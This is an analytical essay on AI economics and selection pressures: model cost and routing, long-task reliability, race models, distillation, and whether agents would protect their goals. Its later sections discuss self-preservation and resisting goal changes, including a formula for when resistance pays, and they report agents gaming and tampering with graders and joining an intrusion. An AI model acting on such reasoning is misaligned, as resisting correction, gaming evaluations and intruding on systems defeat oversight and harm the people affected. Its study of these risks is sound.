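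A small model can also lose its price advantage if too few people share it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a model with 1.7 billion parameters on one of Nvidia's large chips. Each token took 994 millijoules of energy with one user and 347 with sixteen. Suppose a small model is 20 times cheaper than a large one when both servers are busy. It loses that advantage if its server is idle 95% of the time while the large model's is always busy. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and say the answer varies from case to case.

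### A test in two buildings

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a home-automation system already running in a house and an office. The system makes five types of model call: sorting requests, classifying them further, controlling devices, planning automations and writing code for them. The researchers used 280 cases to test seven models running on their own computer and two hosted by Anthropic.

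The best local model, Gemma4 26B, got 90.7% right overall, against 95.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. It was clearly worse only at writing code, where it got 80% against Sonnet's 100%. It also made five more mistakes than Sonnet at controlling devices, and this difference might have been clear in a larger sample. Gemma4 26B uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token, but its total exceeds the 10-billion-parameter limit for a small model. The best of the smaller models got 78.6%.

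The researchers then tried 46 requests on the live system and set aside three that failed for reasons unrelated to the models. With Sonnet used only for planning and code, the system succeeded on 39 of the remaining 43, the same number as with Sonnet used for everything, at 28% of the cost. With only local models, it succeeded on 35. One person judged the results and knew which set-up had produced each. The cost comparison leaves out the local computer, which Nvidia supplied through a grant.

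The number of calls was a poor guide to cost. In the 280 cases, 81% of the spending on Sonnet went on controlling devices, because that prompt has to list every device in the building. A developer could therefore move most of the spending to a cheap model by switching only the device-control calls.

Some small models failed in ways that an average score would hide. Gemma4 E2B, one of the smallest, acted on 87% of requests for devices the building did not have, usually by operating a different device. Another small model never operated anything, so it was right only on the impossible requests. But the expensive set-up made a similar mistake in the live test. Someone asked it to turn on the lights when the living-room door opened, and it switched on every light in the house. The cheaper set-ups correctly replied that the door had no sensor.

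### How routing works

In the home-automation system, a developer decides in advance which model gets each type of call. A router decides case by case. One kind reads the request and chooses a model before any work begins. Another kind is the cascade described earlier. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, set out a typical procedure:

1. The cheap model attempts the task and estimates how uncertain it is.
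2. Ordinary software checks whether the answer has the right format and would run.
3. If the answer fails either test, a second small model tries to repair it, and the software checks it again.
4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system passes the task to the large model.

Suppose a cheap agent costs $0.10 per attempt and handles 70% of tasks, and an expensive agent costs $1 per attempt and can do the rest. If the cheap agent tries every task first and hands the 30% it can't do to the expensive agent, the average cost per task is $0.10 + 0.30 × $1 = $0.40. That is 60% less than sending every task to the expensive agent.

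This assumes that the system detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the average cost is 0.10 + 0.30d, and a fraction 0.30(1 − d) of all tasks fail undetected. Each undetected failure loses the stake, V + L, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

| Failures caught | Average running cost | Wrong without warning | Stake above which the expensive agent should do everything |
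|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.40 | 0% | None |
| 90% | $0.37 | 3% | $21 |
| 67% | $0.30 | 10% | $7 |
| 0% | $0.10 | 30% | $3 |

Worse checking lowers a system's cost, so a company that compares systems by cost will tend to keep the one that misses the most failures, unless it measures mistakes separately.

A check can also be too strict. If it escalated 65% of the tasks the cheap agent did correctly, as well as all its failures, the average cost would rise to about 86 cents and most of the savings would disappear. Real routers make this mistake. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), routers that missed only 6–11% of the cases needing a more expensive method also chose too expensive a method in 63–71% of cases.

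Passing a task on is useful only if the expensive agent can do it. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out that two models often fail on the same hard cases, and that the larger one sometimes fails on cases the smaller one gets right. If the $1 agent solved only half the tasks it received, the average cost would still be $0.40, but 15% of tasks would fail. Each extra success from passing tasks on would cost $2.

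### Do routers beat a coin toss?

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. They compared each router with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that matched the router's cost. No router did better than the random choice, and one did more than 10 percentage points worse.

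One reason is that the cheap model was already very good, only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 at 4% of the cost. By the break-even calculation, using Opus for everything would be worthwhile only if the stake were at least 60 times its cost per question. Even with perfect information about each question's difficulty, a router would have gained at most one percentage point from having more than two models to choose from.

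The study is also evidence against narrow models. If models had different specialities, knowing a question's subject as well as its difficulty should make it much easier to predict which model will answer correctly. Wang and colleagues found only a small improvement, so a model that was better at one kind of question was usually better at the others too. But all the questions were in English and needed a single answer, and none of the 26 models was the kind of specialist Belcak and colleagues recommend, fine-tuned for one company's repetitive work.

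Other results are better for routers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) cites a benchmark on which good routers beat the best single model, because different models failed on different questions. Wang and colleagues also found that choosing by subject worked better on an older set of models, which differed more from each other. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) predicted a model's mistakes from its internal activity before it answered. On school mathematics problems, their router got 94.1% right for $0.43, while a random choice among five models got 92.0% right for $1.00. But a random choice is easier to beat than two well-chosen models, and customers of closed models can't see the internal activity this router needs.

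### Errors over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at 99.9%. A difference too small to notice on a short test can therefore determine whether an agent is useful for a long job.

Suppose the 99% agent costs $0.10 per 100 steps and the 99.9% agent costs $1. If failures do no harm and are easy to spot, the cheap agent is the better choice for a 100-step task, at 27 cents per success against $1.10. For a 500-step task, the cheap agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, and each success costs about $76, against $8.25 for the expensive agent. The expensive agent is cheaper per success for tasks longer than about 250 steps.

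The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task where they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Errors were not independent, because models made more of them when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models largely avoided it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 4% as one type of task got longer.

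Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that it does, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that success rates at different task lengths can't settle the question. The risk could seem to fall only because some tasks are harder than others, even if it is constant or rising within each task.

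How much work cheap agents can take on depends on how failures are distributed. If every step carries a small risk of failure, a long job needs a reliable agent throughout. If a few hard tasks cause most of the failures, a cheap agent can do the other tasks.

Cheap models can also make up for errors by voting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small models without a reasoning mode to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes just over a million moves. Each call chose a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers with warning signs such as the wrong format. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

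p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of two votes, the chance of getting each step right is about 99.99%. The $0.10 agent would then complete 100 steps 99% of the time for about $0.20, making it cheaper and more reliable than the $1 agent.

This is the best answer to the compounding argument, but it only works for some tasks. The researchers had already divided the puzzle into steps, and each step had one correct answer that software could compare exactly. In most office work, deciding what the steps should be is a large part of the job. Voting, like retrying, fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

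### When the work changes

A narrow agent has to save enough to cover its development cost before the job changes or a better general model appears. If it costs $20,000 to build and saves 90 cents a task, it needs more than 22,000 tasks to break even. A general model can often take on a new job with a new prompt.

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had its own fine-tuned legal model. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, it abandoned this model after general ones from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it on Harvey's own legal benchmark. Harvey now uses different outside models for different tasks. Models still have much room to improve on difficult legal work. In June 2026, Harvey (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5 had set a record on the company's test of complete legal tasks by meeting every requirement on 13.3% of them.

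A more successful specialist is Composer 2.5, a model Cursor trains for its own programming tool. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer scored 63.2% on Cursor's benchmark, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate comparison, Composer cost $0.44 per task and Opus cost $4.14. But Cursor built Composer from Kimi K2.5, a general open-weight model from Moonshot, so even a successful specialist can depend on someone continuing to produce general models.

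### Pairing cheap and frontier models

Cursor also tested how to divide one large job between models. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how hundreds of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided the work, and worker agents wrote the code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the cost of each combination of models.

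| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The first three combinations and GPT-5.5 all eventually passed every test. Cursor graded the other two only informally. In Lin's comparison, the cheapest combination cost 87% less than GPT-5.5, but the two differ in planner as well as worker. Replacing only the Opus workers with Composer saved 74%. Grok 4.5, a single mid-priced general model, cost only 44% more than the cheapest combination, so most of the savings came from avoiding expensive workers, and dividing the work between two models saved less.

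The planner's choices also affected what the workers cost. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but its workers used several times as many tokens. Cursor sells Composer, so it benefits if customers believe these results. The test also suited cheap workers unusually well because the manual described exactly what to build.

Harvey uses a cascade in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 does routine legal tasks and calls Fable 5 for those it classifies as too difficult, according to an article on the Chinese site ifeng based partly on a Wall Street Journal report. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, says such arrangements greatly reduce costs while maintaining or improving performance, but the article gives no figures. The real savings depend on how often GLM-5.2 fails at a task it should have passed on and nobody notices, because a spending figure doesn't include those failures.

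In Cursor's cheapest run, the workers produced most of the tokens, but the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the cost. The 2026 market had a similar gap between shares of tokens and shares of revenue.

### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

People were arguing about narrow and general AI well before language models became useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen responded to proposals to build AI only as a tool that gives advice and leaves the acting to humans. Gwern argued that such tools would lose to agents for two reasons. An agent is faster and cheaper because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action. It can also become more intelligent by choosing what data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power.

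In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people want particular tasks done, and that developers can meet this demand with many separate services, each with a limited job and limited resources. A service could have broad knowledge and still perform only a narrow task. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do anything a general agent could, including develop new services, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

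Current systems have much of the structure that Drexler described. In Cursor's experiment, separate agents planned, wrote code, reviewed it and settled conflicts, and the work ended when the database was finished. But developers mostly provide these services by giving general models narrow instructions, and the weak specialisation that Wang and colleagues found helps explain why. So far, selection has more clearly favoured dividing work into narrow jobs than using specialised models.

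Gwern's argument about speed has held up well. Cursor's agents made up to 1,000 changes to the code per second, too many for a person to approve. The argument about intelligence has some support too. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 model could not complete four steps of their task in a single answer, while R1, its reasoning version, could complete more than 100. R1 has more control over how much computation it uses, which is one of the advantages Gwern predicted.

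Companies have been slower to let agents work alone than one would expect from Gwern's argument. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes ten steps about 90% of the time, so many of these jobs may be short enough for a cheap model. As companies let agents work for longer, reliability will matter more, unless they can divide the work into steps that software can check.

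## Why do developers still compete on maximum capability?

Cheap models took over much of the work in 2026, but the leading developers kept training stronger ones. Part of the reason is that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Every animal, by contrast, has to grow its own brain, and much of what it learns is lost when it dies.

### A cost paid once

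Suppose training costs $1 billion and the model's copies complete a trillion tasks. Training then adds $1 billion / 1 trillion = $0.001, or a tenth of a cent, to the cost of each task. If the copies complete only a billion tasks, it adds a dollar. A developer with many customers can therefore afford to train a more capable model than a developer with few.

Leading models don't last long, though. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. To complete a trillion tasks in ten months, a model would have to do more than three billion a day. A developer that has to train a successor every year has to spend another billion dollars on training each time.

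Other costs are more like a brain's, because every task uses energy and computing time, however many copies share the cost of training. Chips are also scarce, and a chip running a large model can't train the next model or run a small one for more customers. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 58% of its revenue, though this covers more than serving customers.

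Some of this spending is committed in advance, so developers have to pay it even if demand falls. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate (정, 2026, *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*).

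### What a lead is worth

By the earlier break-even calculation, the most extra a user will pay for the better of two agents is the difference in their success rates multiplied by the stake, V + L. If the agents succeed 95% and 80% of the time and the stake is $30, the better one can charge up to $4.50 more per task. If the weaker one improves to 94%, the premium falls to 30 cents, even though the better agent hasn't changed. A developer that wants to keep charging a premium therefore has to keep improving its agent.

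Developers can charge a much larger premium for tasks that only a frontier model can do. The customer's alternative is to hire a human expert or leave the task undone, so cheap models don't limit the price. There may be few such tasks at any time, but a stronger model can create new ones.

A frontier model can be valuable even if hardly anyone buys it. Its developer can distil it into cheaper models that sell widely, so a model with few running copies may have many descendants. The developer can also use it for AI research, to build the next model sooner. Token counts don't measure either benefit.

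### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can speed up by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

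First suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1.

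If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. If the leader's safety is s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, which would give it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks.

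With µ = 2, so that capability varies over twice as wide a range as safety, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. But adding teams can reduce it when they know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With the importance of capability set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

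The model better explains why rivals might neglect safety than why they spend so much on capability. In the model, teams can't buy capability, and they race because it assumes that the first to finish takes the only prize. In the AI market, however, the lead has changed hands several times. Critics might start from *To regulate or not* (2019), which divides the race into many rounds.

In that model, careless developers move faster and save money by skipping precautions, but each bears the risk of its own accidents. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out.

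Later papers disagree about whether fear of disaster would stop a race. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the disaster could be, because coming second is so bad. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Much of this disagreement is about the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

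Developers have recently started to tell each other more about their capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

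In the race model, such openness makes disaster more likely. But Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on loss, and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. The race model leaves out such agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supports a pause only if other well-resourced developers in several countries stop too.

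### Copiers and innovators

A follower can let the leader find out what works and then copy it. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making anyone better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth $10. Innovators always work it out, at a cost of $4, so they earn $6. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation for nothing, but each generation there is a 10% chance that conditions change and the old behaviour stops working. While nearly everyone innovates, copiers are right 90% of the time and earn $9, so they multiply. They then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be generations old. If i is the share of innovators and q is a copier's average chance of being right, then in the long run

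q = 0.9(i + (1 − i)q)

Copiers stop spreading when they earn $6, which happens when q = 0.6 and innovators make up about 17% of the population (i ≈ 0.17). Everyone then earns exactly what they earned before anyone copied. If conditions change 30% of the time instead, the innovators' share is 64%, because copied information goes out of date sooner.

Early theorists saw copiers as scroungers. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* explains that in later models, copying benefits the whole population under certain conditions, and that accurate copying lets humans accumulate skills over generations. AI developers can also build on earlier work, since they can improve what they copy.

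*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) compared copying with innovating in a computer tournament. In each round, an agent could try to discover a new behaviour, observe another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew for a payoff that could change over time. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did best, even when copying took no less effort than innovating. The winner learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. Copying worked well because agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so a copier saw other agents' successes and few of their failures.

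AI developers also have to expose their best work to earn money from it, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. They can protect themselves better than the agents in the tournament could, by restricting access or keeping a model for their own use. They also guard their methods. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it had aimed the deletions at information that could speed up other developers.

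### Distillation across borders

Distillation is the most direct way to copy a model's abilities without its weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Even at $1 each, the answers would cost only about $5,000, not counting the earlier cost of training Qwen itself.

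In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competitors on their models' outputs. At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that Chinese developers used outputs from American models, but not how much weaker their own models would be without those outputs. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

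Distillation can't fully replace innovation, because it doesn't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers also copying, by building products on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did with Composer.

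### Does leading pay?

Anthropic's accounts give some evidence for both sides. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up about 47% from the previous quarter and roughly twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Customers were willing to pay a leading developer a great deal, even while many were looking for savings. But price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, as one would expect if rivals were catching up.

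The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. Without about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure spending was about 68 cents in the third quarter of 2025, judging by the growth rates that 정 reports. By Sacra's figures, it was $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Revenue therefore grew much faster than this spending over the year, though spending grew faster in the latest quarter. The ratio doesn't show how profitable it was to serve customers, because the spending covers other things too.

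Falling behind may also slow a developer's growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', although he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. PYMNTS (2026), in *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models*, reported in June that customers were also trying to cut costs.

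These accounts combine frontier models with cheaper ones, and training with inference, so they can't show whether the strongest model earned back its cost. Companies that follow the frontier with cheaper models haven't obviously done better, since the developers of the most used Chinese models struggle to make money from their traffic.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, a developer may want the strongest possible model even if it can't sell it. Faster progress makes a lead more valuable, even if the lead doesn't last longer. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of a rival has a model about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every four months, the same lead makes the model about 2.8 times as capable. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research also gives rivals no chance to distil it.

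Developers report that AI has large effects on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research progress may not have sped up as much, because it also depends on experiments, computing power and good ideas.

The data on progress can be explained in different ways. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the acceleration came from human research rather than from AI doing research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, progress should slow once the company has used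 up the backlog.

Anthropic's progress also sped up in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Both companies may have sped up by using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason, and Anthropic may simply have done so later. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle the cause, since much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

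In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, although it often means AI that builds them without human direction. AI could help scientists in this way without speeding up overall progress much, particularly if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

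Developers can keep competing on capability because they expect returns that no one has measured yet. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus says the company may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, though no existing model has crossed it. A prospectus is partly an advertisement, so investors have reason to discount this. But Mowshowitz reads the same document as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to build better AI. A company that believes this will keep paying for the strongest model it can train, even while most of its customers would be satisfied with a cheaper one.

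## Does selection favour agents that keep their own goals?

Developers already use AI to help build their next models. If AI systems take over more of this work, the goals of one generation could influence those of the next, and competition might favour systems that keep their goals.

Goal stability can mean either holding to an assigned task or resisting attempts to change one's goals. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, should keep to the refund policy however long a customer argues, but it should adopt a new policy as soon as the manager writes one. If it also resisted the manager, the shop would replace it.

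Selection could easily produce the opposite fault. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful and pleasing, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic. Such an agent is easy to correct but also easy to talk out of its task. An agent that accepts changes only from the right people would serve buyers best, but that is harder than resisting everyone or obliging everyone.

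### Holding to a task

An agent may gradually depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. During a long job, the original instructions become a small part of the text its model works from, which also includes tool results, the agent's own notes and messages from other people.

Success rates alone can't measure goal drift, because an agent can fail while still pursuing its assigned goal. A better test would check whether the agent still favours that goal over a competing one late in a job, and compare its choices with those of a fresh copy in the same situation.

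The tester also has to decide what counts as an agent's goal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's computers. These agents strayed from the task their developers intended, but if their goal was a high score, they may have pursued it very persistently.

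Goals can also change from one version to the next. If each new version has a 98% chance of keeping a goal, the goal has only a 36% chance of lasting through fifty versions. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a hundred modifications an hour, fifty versions would take half an hour.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect it. Suppose an agent's goal is to make a library's catalogue as complete as possible. If someone gives it a different goal, it will stop working on the catalogue, and the catalogue will end up less complete. The agent's present goal therefore gives it a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell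 gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Omohundro, quoted by Boudry and Friederich, expected AIs to have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people explicitly built them otherwise. The argument doesn't involve natural selection, so it could apply to the first agent of its kind.

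How strong the reason is depends on the situation. Let D be how much worse the future would be, by the agent's present goal, if somebody changed that goal. Let r be how much resistance would reduce the chance of the change, and c the damage that resistance itself would do to the goal, for instance if people caught the agent and shut it down. Resisting makes sense only if

rD > c

With D = 100, r = 0.1 and c = 5, the agent has a reason to resist. But if its task will be over in an hour and its developer plans to retrain it next week, D is zero. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that have open-ended goals and understand that people may change those goals. A developer can also try to make deference part of the goal, as in "complete the catalogue unless the librarian tells you to stop".

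Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, rejects the assumption that AI systems have goals of this kind. Animals have persistent drives tied to a sense of self, whereas programs have narrow targets that depend on context. A language model does nothing until someone sends it a request. Boudry also quotes Eric Drexler, who observes that one AI system may consist of dozens of models called up for brief tasks, with no lasting entity that would have goals to protect.

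In an earlier essay, Boudry pointed out that chess computers now play far better than any human but are no harder to control than before, which shows that skill alone needn't produce self-preservation. But no move on a chessboard can stop a developer from changing the program, so r is always zero for them. Boudry and Friederich themselves write that many people expect strong incentives to build AI systems that understand their own situation. The point about waiting for requests is also weaker for agents than for models, because the software around an agent can keep calling its model for days without a new request. Experiments are needed to find out whether the goals of such agents are consistent enough for Omohundro's argument to apply.

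### Programs that design their successors

Harris's model shows how AI systems that design their own successors could evolve over many generations. Each program proposes possible successors with probabilities that people can't control. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants.

The programs form a branching tree, with the first program at the root. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a biological population can return to an earlier type. Harris assumes that a lineage of self-designed programs never returns to an earlier program, because there are so many possible programs and each round of design can change so much.

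If each program designs exactly one successor, there are no variants to select among, so selection can't stop fitness from falling. If programs can design several successors, selection can act, but a program's long-run success then depends on how good its distant descendants are.

Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If one copy of program n leads to Z(s) descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is

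g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases

The exponent is the factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run. Growth compounds, so it is the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in successive generations. If that fitness alternates between 4 and 1, the lineage grows by a factor of √(4 × 1) = 2 per generation. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 will outgrow it, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 1 is 2.5.

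A program can therefore be very successful now while its lineage falls behind in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After ten, A has 3 descendants and B has 768.

A descendant's lineage exponent, which measures the lineage's long-run potential, can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total already includes everything the descendant produces. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

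In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better successor or a worse one. The first step raises or lowers fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. A lineage that improves at every step approaches a fitness of 2. If the first successor is worse, the lineage drops to 1/2 and can never rise above 1.

### Locked copies

One way to limit such losses is to require every program to have at least a fixed chance, η (eta), of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris proves that the population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 20, the population in the long run at least doubles each generation on average. But its average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

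The locking condition described earlier is stronger. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up locked and at or near the highest reachable fitness.

Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Even if all unlocked programs already had a fitness of 2, a tenth of their offspring would be locked copies, which never have unlocked offspring. The unlocked share of the population would therefore fall by a tenth each generation, to 12% after 20 generations and 0.5% after 50. The fittest locked copies displace the rest. Copies with a fitness of 1.9 would halve in number relative to copies with a fitness of 2 about every 14 generations. The best program found so far remains in the population and keeps multiplying, however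 bad later designs are.

This guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can be so much fitter than its predecessors that all their locked copies become irrelevant, and most of its own offspring may be useless. In Harris's example, programs with zero fitness can remain nearly 1 − η of the population.

The AI market has so far looked more like this second case, since customers have moved on from leading models within months. Harris also assumes that a program's fitness never changes. If users' needs change, an exact copy of last year's best agent may attract nobody. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version as a fallback while trying new ones.

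High fitness does not guarantee safety either. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the population would be unsafe even if the other programs were good. Harris shows that average usefulness settles at the level expected of the fittest programs if, among other conditions, the harm a program can do is limited. If programs can also earn computing power by deceiving evaluators, the population converges on maximum deception too.

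### Survival of the flattest

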